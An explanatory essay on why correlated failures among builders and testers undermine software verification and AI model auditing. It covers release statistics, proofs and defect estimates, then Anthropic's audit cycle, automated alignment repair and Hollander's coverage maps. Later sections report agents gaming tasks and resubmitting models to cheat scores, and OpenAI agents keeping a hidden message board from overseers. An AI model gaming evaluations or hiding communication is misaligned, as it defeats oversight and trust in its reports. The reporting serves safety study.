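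A team should not treat agreement between models as confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. The sample is too small to estimate how often models share errors, but these models were often confident when they were all wrong.

### Inputs on which every copy fails

Christiano met the same problem in his proposals for combining agents. In reliability amplification, copies of an agent outvote one that goes wrong by chance, such as a person who has a destructive urge one day in a million. But a clever enough argument might persuade any copy of that person to sabotage the work, and if it did, ten copies who read it would all do so. He calls such an input an attack, and he calls the problem of making a group harder to attack than its members "security amplification."

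In the notation above, m(x) = 1 for an attack, so adding copies doesn't help. Christiano proposes changing what each copy sees. The group should split every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack that works on one person. No member then sees anything complex enough to be an attack, and any attack on the whole group has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A second round builds a group out of groups, and so on.

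He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a person is to come up with it when picking questions at random. A piece tends to be simpler than the question it came from if many other questions could have led to it. For example, "When did this happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If a question has 16 pieces, each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about the whole.

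Whether any of this works depends on how rare simple attacks are. Ten people each trying a random question every 30 seconds would try about two million a year. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful person, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. He doesn't know where between those numbers the assumption becomes unsafe, and he expects his measure of complexity to need replacing.

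The method also makes the group less capable. If no member may read a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and have to look up every word. Christiano accepts such losses as long as the remaining simple steps can still be combined into any kind of reasoning, which is an open question. Safe pieces can also combine into something unsafe, which is in effect an interface defect. For example, if one member works out what the user wants and another works out which action would best achieve it, the group is then pursuing its own guess at the user's goals, although neither member did anything wrong.

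Software teams have already encountered mild attacks. Heumann's reviewer accepted the comments in which other agents justified departures from the original game. Other reviewers reading the same comments might have accepted them too, however many there were. Giving a tester only the specification and the interface keeps the tester from seeing those comments, and is a small-scale version of Christiano's remedy.

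### Persuasive errors and unlimited effort

An attack can arise without anyone intending it. The critic who compared AI overseers with Godzilla describes an agent far down a tree that ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and includes an argument. Most such replies go nowhere. But people pass the most convincing ones upward, and a huge tree produces a huge number of candidates, so the reply that reaches the top may be extraordinarily persuasive whether or not it is true.

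In a tree with three levels, where each person consults ten others, the bottom level gives 1,000 answers. Even if only one in 1,000 such answers is wrong but persuasive enough that everyone who sees it passes it up, there is a 63% chance that at least one reaches the top. Nobody knows the real rate, and this calculation assumes the worst case, in which a single answer persuades everyone.

One commenter thought objections like this proved less than the critic supposed, because HCH, a hypothetical tree of people consulting copies of themselves, doesn't have to be efficient. It could spend over 99% of its effort on robustness, with many teams working on a question in parallel and criticising one another, more like science than like a company. Bad bureaucracy would make HCH slow, but that is no reason to expect its answers to be wrong.

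The critic answered that the limit is ability. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't identify someone who can, so hiring more people to judge the experts leaves the same problem of choosing the judges. The person at the top also has to decide to put effort into robustness and know how to make that effort useful.

The commenter replied that the person at the top could pass the question unchanged to whole communities of researchers, let everyone trace a subquestion back to its source, and have them ask about anything unclear. A hand-picked team could also take that person's place. He was "pretty confident" that such a team would find a fix for each problem, as people in the discussion had so far. The critic didn't accept this as evidence, because watching a scheme work won't reveal that it has overlooked a question nobody has thought of. The commenter was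 less sure about iterated amplification, which has to train a model on the tree's answers and can't use such elaborate structures.

The example with easy and hard cases suggests that the disagreement is about whether testers can catch some of the errors in the hard cases, as the commenter's optimism requires. If each tester misses 90% of these errors, 100 independent testers will all miss the same one only about 0.003% of the time, so spending 99% of the effort on checking would work very well. If each tester misses 100%, the checking won't catch any of them.

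It also requires someone to recognise the right answer. With a 90% miss rate, about ten of the 100 testers report the error and 90 report none, so a majority vote would dismiss the ten. In software, one of the ten can supply a counterexample that anyone can run. For many of their questions, the people in HCH have only arguments, so the critic's point about fake experts applies in full. He said he would be a lot more optimistic about a version of the scheme that could run experiments.

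### What the remedies change

Each of the usual remedies lowers m(x) for some cases and leaves others as they were.

A fresh context removes the builder's arguments from the tester's view, but the two still share the same training. If a long discussion of other issues led the builder to overlook simultaneous claims, a new session may well consider them. But if the model generally overlooks them, the new session will too. This may be part of the reason Song's fresh sessions found no more planted errors than a review in the original session.

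Running the program produces a result that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. The tester still chooses the input and the expected answer, and either choice can reflect a mistake the tester shares with the builder, as when Luu's agents tested four streams of data with identical contents. Random generators help because they produce different difficult cases than a model does. Regehr's two tools generated C programs without using information about which are typical, and they found errors in a compiler that passed 99% of its tests. But they miss errors that occur only in parts of the language they never generate.

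When there is nothing to run, Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They asked each model to judge a claim and, separately, its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check can reveal an error even when nobody knows which claim is true. In their tests, this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A team could question its testers about a specification this way, but a tester that passes may still be consistently wrong.

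A person's judgement differs from a model's more than another model's does. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 5.79 votes on the questions where the nine models were worth 2.18. The comparison favours people, though, because a majority of people defined the right answers. People also share blind spots. Among Knight and Leveson's students, the one with more than ten years of professional experience had failures in common with one who had none. People are most useful when they know something that isn't in the specification. A shopkeeper who has watched customers click "pay" twice can report a problem that no model reading the specification would find.

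### What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

Machine-checked proofs are another way to deal with correlated failure. The builder or any other model writes a proof that the program has some property, and a small, well-tested checker verifies every step. Even if the prover shares the builder's blind spots, the checker rejects any false step. If the proof's assumptions hold, it establishes that property for every case, including the ones nobody thought of.

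Such proofs have required too much work for most teams. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. AI models that write the proofs could greatly reduce that work.

A proof covers only what it states. For example, a proof might show that single-threaded programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing couldn't establish this, because no one can run every input. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

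Suppose a model proves that the payment service's storage never returns "new" twice for the same key, on the condition that each claim finishes before the next begins. Builder and tester had both assumed this condition. The proof is correct, but it also holds for the original two-step code, which fails when two claims arrive together.

One advantage of proofs over tests here is that they can't leave out an assumption. Someone trying to prove that the whole service charges at most once per key will find that the proof fails unless the creation time in each key is correct. No test with a shared clock would have revealed this. The prover has to state the condition in the theorem, where a reader can check whether anyone guarantees it. Nobody does, because the shop supplies the time and its clock may run fast. The designers could have the service issue the time instead.

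That only helps if somebody reads the theorem. A model trying to complete a proof can add a convenient assumption, or prove something easy, as Luu's agents did when told to use the proof tool Verus. If the assumptions contradict one another, the model can prove anything. Even a sound theorem relies on the compiler, the hardware and the card network behaving as it assumes, and proving it doesn't show that customers wanted the property.

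A theorem's statement and assumptions are usually much shorter than the code and the proof, so they are a good place to focus limited human attention. Someone other than the builder and the prover should write the statement from the specification before the proof begins, and approve any assumption the prover adds. Testers should then use ordinary tests to try to violate those assumptions, for example by setting a shop's clock an hour fast.

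## Deciding when to stop testing and release

A build-and-test cycle normally ends with a clean run, in which every test passes. The team then decides whether to release the product based on how often it could still fail in use.

### What a clean run supports

Suppose the payment service handles each request wrongly with probability p, and the testers try N requests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

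(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, more than 95% of such runs would contain a failure. A team with N clean tests can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/N. With 3,000 clean tests, that is 1 in 1,000. A service that handles a million payments a day could meet this standard and still get almost 1,000 of them wrong every day.

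The rule holds only if the tests are independent draws from real use. Running the same 300 requests ten times counts as 300 tests. The repaired compiler handled Regehr's 200,000 random C programs without a failure, which puts its failure rate below about 1 in 67,000, but only for the kind of program the generator produces.

A random sample is also a poor way to find rare defects. If two requests with the same key arrive together once in 100,000 requests, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including such a pair. A tester who deliberately sends simultaneous claims will find the double charge much sooner. A team needs hand-picked tests like this one, but it also needs random samples to estimate the failure rate, because nobody knows how often the hand-picked cases occur in real use.

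The limit also depends on the oracle. If the oracle recognises only 40% of failures, the limit rises from 3/N to 7.5/N. Clean tests set no limit on failures it never recognises. For example, if the builder and the tester both wrongly believe the service should refuse a key that is exactly 24 hours old, three million clean tests give no information about how often it refuses one.

### Tests that guided a repair

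Suppose 5 of the 3,000 tests fail, the builder fixes the causes, and then all 3,000 pass. The team still can't claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because the builder kept working until those tests passed. Similar requests could still fail, as happened with the lookup table in *SpecBench*.

A repair also changes the program, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make it. They see no way to be confident that a repair added no new fault except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

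The team therefore needs a new random sample after the last repair. It should keep running the old tests, but it can't count them towards N.

New samples can also mislead if the team keeps drawing them until one produces no failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and repairs don't lower it, each new run of 3,000 tests has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean run in 20 attempts is 64%. A report of a clean run should therefore include the number of failed runs that came before it.

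### Failure rates too low to measure

Some software has to be far more reliable than this. The usual requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

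Engineers had hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which use the failure rates measured during debugging to predict the rate after the next repair. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six repairs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

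Testing removes the most frequent failures first, so further testing improves reliability more and more slowly. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test team is very unlikely to find such a fault, but if a million copies were running, each of these faults would cause an error about every two days.

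Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a long period without failures is worth to somebody who starts with no opinion about the program. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A payment service that has run for 30 days without failure has an even chance of running for another 30 days without failure, and a 10% chance of running for another 270. It must already have run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for another billion.

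Other evidence, such as a company's track record, provides limited help. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. That is reassuring for a payment service but far too low for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a long test without failures improves confidence, but not dramatically.

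*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an earlier version of Butler and Finelli's paper, explains why a second, separately written program doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million. After 100 years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they concluded that the programs fail independently, they would expect a joint failure only once in 10 billion hours, a thousand times too optimistic.

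Regulators and standards bodies have had to accept these limits. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the plane's software.

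A payment service is much easier to test than a flight computer, because testers can send requests faster than customers do. At 1,000 requests a second, 3 billion tests take 35 days, which is enough in principle to support a claim of one failure in a billion requests. But the sample would have to include every circumstance that matters once in a billion requests, at about the frequency it occurs in real use. Nobody knows all those circumstances, so in practice the quality of the sample limits what testing can show long before the number of tests does.

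### Estimating what two testers both missed

Another way to decide when to stop is to estimate how many defects remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Two testers can estimate the number of defects in a similar way, by searching the same version separately and counting the defects they both found.

Suppose the first tester finds 40 defects, the second finds 30, and 24 of them are the same. The second tester found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If the second tester finds 60% of all defects, the 30 it found are 60% of the total, which is therefore

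40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about 4 remain.

Now suppose there are 20 more defects that neither tester can detect. The testers' reports would be the same as before, with 40 and 30 defects found and 24 in common, so the estimate of remaining defects would still be 4 when 24 actually remain.

The estimate can be badly wrong even when every defect is detectable. Suppose there are 100 defects, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two testers finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 50, with 34 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 74. Together they have found 66, so the estimate is that about 8 remain, when in fact 34 do. The error arises because similar testers tend to miss the same defects, and two copies of one model probably overlap a great deal in what they miss.

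Testers who use very different methods can instead make the estimate too high, because each tends to find what the other misses. Chance also matters with numbers this small. If the testers had happened to share 20 defects instead of 24, the estimate would have been 10 remaining.

A defect estimate from two similar AI testers is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to continue testing, but a low one is only a weak reason to stop. Both testers must finish before the builder repairs anything, and somebody has to decide which of their reports describe the same defect.

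### A report that lists what nobody tested

A pass rate leaves out the most useful information for a release decision, which is what the team did not test. A release report for the payment service could look like this:

| Entry | Payment service |
|---|---|
| Version | Includes the last repair, with no changes since |
| Random sample | 3,000 new requests drawn from last month's traffic, no failures; two earlier samples had failures |
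| Two separate testers | 46 defects, all repaired; at least 4 more probably remain |
| Withdrawn tests | One, because the specification allows the reply it rejected |
| Tested only with a stand-in | The card network |
| Never tested | Shops whose clocks run fast; a power cut during a write; three or more simultaneous claims for one key |
| Accepted by | The person who decided that the untested cases can wait |

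The last three entries need the most care. Someone who knows the shops may notice that fast clocks are common and ask for a fast-clock test before release, which a 100% pass rate would not prompt anyone to do.

A person should make the final decision, because a rule that every test must pass can block correct programs, as it did in Sion and April's experiment. The decision also depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can undo it. An aircraft maker can't learn about crashes by releasing a plane to a few customers first, but a shop can refund a double charge, so the company could start by releasing the service to 1% of shops. It could compare the charges on the card network with the keys in the requests every night, which would give it an oracle for real use. After 300,000 payments without a mismatch, it could estimate that the rate of double charges for those shops is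 below about 1 in 100,000.

### When the product is a trained model

A language model is much harder to release on this kind of evidence. Nobody can write a complete specification of honest or harmless behaviour, so testers often have no agreed way to judge whether an output is correct. Engineers also don't assemble a model from separately specified parts, so testers can examine only the whole. The usual repair is more training, which can change the model's behaviour anywhere, so earlier test results may not hold for the retrained model.

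Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a cycle for such a product. Developers take a model that has learned from large amounts of text and train it to be helpful, harmless and honest. They audit it several times during this training, using very different methods, such as reading its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to a version from before the problem, change the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if they find another warning sign.

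The essay's approach relies on the uncertain assumptions that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model without them is then very likely to be aligned. The essay gives a modest example from practice, in which audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found that the model was gaming coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed this.

Anthropic recognises that reusing the audits weakens them, since each round gives another chance for a bad model to get through. With many good audits, the loop might be safe to run thousands of times, but with two or three audits and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. Much depends on how often training produces a good model in the first place. Suppose good models always pass and bad ones pass 5% of the time:

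| Share of training attempts that produce a good model | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 7 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

The audits are equally good in every row, so a long series of failed attempts is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes, and to test it with an audit that wasn't used in the loop. The calculation also assumes that retraining doesn't teach the model to avoid the audits. If it did, the last column would be worse.

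Anthropic proposes testing the audits by having one group of researchers, who know every audit, train a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. If the model gets past them, the audits need work. Failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers would have tried only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned. The essay limits its proposal to models at roughly the level of human experts, and Anthropic expects both of the essay's bets to become less safe with models that reason much better than people.

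### Agents that repair other models

Researchers have since automated part of this cycle. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agent then read its score and the other agents' results and tried again in a new session.

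The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method had closed, and combined the benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them gave a total of zero. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

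| Behaviour | What counted as a failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answering a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | 60% |
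| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These scores come from the tests that guided the repairs, so the held-out results matter more. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues also applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and these improved too. The trained models did better in almost all conditions of Petri, an audit in which another model invents scenarios to provoke the behaviour over several turns. When agents worked on only one benchmark,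 the improvement did not generalise, which is a good reason to vary the visible tests.

A model can pass a check on general abilities even if those abilities have declined. The evaluator rejected a method only if a model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were clearly below the original's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that meant a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Every winning method passed, yet the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all ten together probably aren't, even though some of the runs started from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse.

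They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, much like drawing new samples until one is clean. None of the winning methods involved cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code and confirmed suspected cheating, so these checks may have missed tricks that the model treats as acceptable.

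In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had used this same audit to improve the model, so the 65% is a score on visible tests.

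The experiments are good evidence that agents can repair bad behaviour we can already measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks. They also point out that the agents need a benchmark to improve against.

### Mapping the situations a model has faced

Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (Hollander, 2026) addresses behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Hollander helped develop coverage-driven verification, a method for testing computer chips and self-driving cars. Engineers list the ways in which situations can vary, such as weather, traffic and type of manoeuvre, and record which combinations they have tried. For a language model, the list might include the kind of request, who made it and how the model should react.

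The proposal responds to incidents at OpenAI. From early May 2026, OpenAI's agents ran a hidden message board inside a store of internal software packages. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it was there, and within days the agents had rebuilt it by other means. Hollander points out that OpenAI lacked a check that would have found the board, rather than having one that was too lenient.

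After an incident like this, Hollander would have the developers go through these steps:

1. Go back to the last saved version of the model that they have good reason to trust.
2. Train it on a few examples for each combination on the map, such as stories in which an AI handles that situation well.
3. Test every combination, and train more on the whole area around any failure.
4. Run the long reinforcement learning that the product needs, then test every combination again.
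5. Repair what this training has damaged. If that doesn't work, return to the version from before it, repair that one and repeat the training.
6. Decide whether the model is safe enough to release, and otherwise wait.

As Hollander says, AI companies already find failures, retrain and retest, but the map is new. After finding the message board, developers would add an entry for the ways agents can communicate, then test other hidden channels too. The map also provides the record of untested combinations that a release report needs.

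No map can cover everything. Six features with ten values each have a million combinations. A map of every pair of values needs only 1,500 entries, but it may miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. An entry can also count as tested when its check is too weak to detect a failure, just as a line of code counts as covered when it runs in a test that checks nothing. The first step works only if earlier tests were good enough to identify a version worth trusting.

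Some of Hollander's other suggestions would bring back parts that engineers can test separately. For example, a second model could act as a guard that can overrule the first. Testers would examine the main model with the guard switched off, then the guard on recorded violations, then both together. If they only tested the two together, the guard could hide a decline in the main model. Hollander also wants models to be able to report impossible tasks to a person, which fits the finding that GPT-5 cheated much less when it could flag a task. However, these reports would miss any problem the model doesn't flag.

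Hollander bases all this on an analogy with other kinds of engineering and offers no experiment. The analogy works best for a model that is mostly well behaved but fails in unusual situations. A model that deliberately hides its behaviour from testers is more like an adversary than a faulty part, and Hollander considers that problem extremely hard.

### Problems that stay hidden

Wentworth doubts that build-and-test cycles can deal with the most serious risks. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that humanity will probably survive if people can see the problems with AI and keep fixing them, so anyone worried about extinction should concentrate on the cases where this doesn't work.

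Repairs can make problems harder to see. Wentworth imagines a manager who pays developers for reducing the number of error messages. Soon the software fails without any message, and customers are no better off. In his view, training a model on people's ratings likewise fixes some real problems but makes the rest less visible, because it rewards the model for every fault that people overlook.

Testers may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody asks whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. Testing whether the generator works won't reveal that danger. Asking another AI what to check may not help either, because the testers may be unable to judge its answer. A medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder can't tell whether an adviser who warns of an explosion is right, and the obvious way to find out is dangerous. Other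 problems take too long to appear. A test of leaded petrol would have had to run for decades to show its harm to people.

If a model's abilities jump suddenly, or the first serious failure is irreversible, developers have to get the design right the first time. Some goals are also difficult to measure. For example, a developer can learn by trial and error how to persuade a voter, but not how to help the voter work out which candidate would bring about the society they want.

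A commenter on the essay objected that it treats the cycle as either working or failing. The commenter argued that training on ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so more of it could be enough if alignment turns out to be moderately difficult. Wentworth replied that ordinary business already provides a lot of trial and error, and that he expects very few cases where this falls just short and more research of the same kind is enough to fix it. Another commenter agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but said people can still learn from experiments and failures before it.

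The longest reply is Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms imagines a very careful project that starts with an AI about as capable as a brilliant human. The AI mostly accepts correction from people, and the project tries to make it do so completely. Harms considers the attempt reckless but not certain to fail, and estimates a 75% chance of getting past a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception, and 30% for confusion about the goal, which multiply to about 11%. The numbers are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the three dangers are unrelated.

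In a comment, Wentworth objected that training rewards a model for appearing to accept correction, which may be easier than actually accepting it. Harms compared the problem to finding out whether a student understands algebra. A teacher can't see into the student's head, but can set harder questions, ask for explanations and leave the room, and each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and would do better to ignore the measurement.

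That goes too far as general advice. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment improved the models' scores on a few benchmarks, and the models also behaved better in tests of a different kind. But those were small models with known faults, and Wentworth's argument concerns capable models with faults that nobody is measuring. The two-tester estimate is a closer comparison for capable models, since it stays at 4 no matter how many defects are invisible to both testers.

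The message board at OpenAI went unnoticed for months because nobody was looking for it, as Wentworth would predict. But OpenAI eventually found it and can now test for others like it, which gives some support to Harms's view. Harms's hope depends on people also finding the worst hidden problems while they can still correct them.
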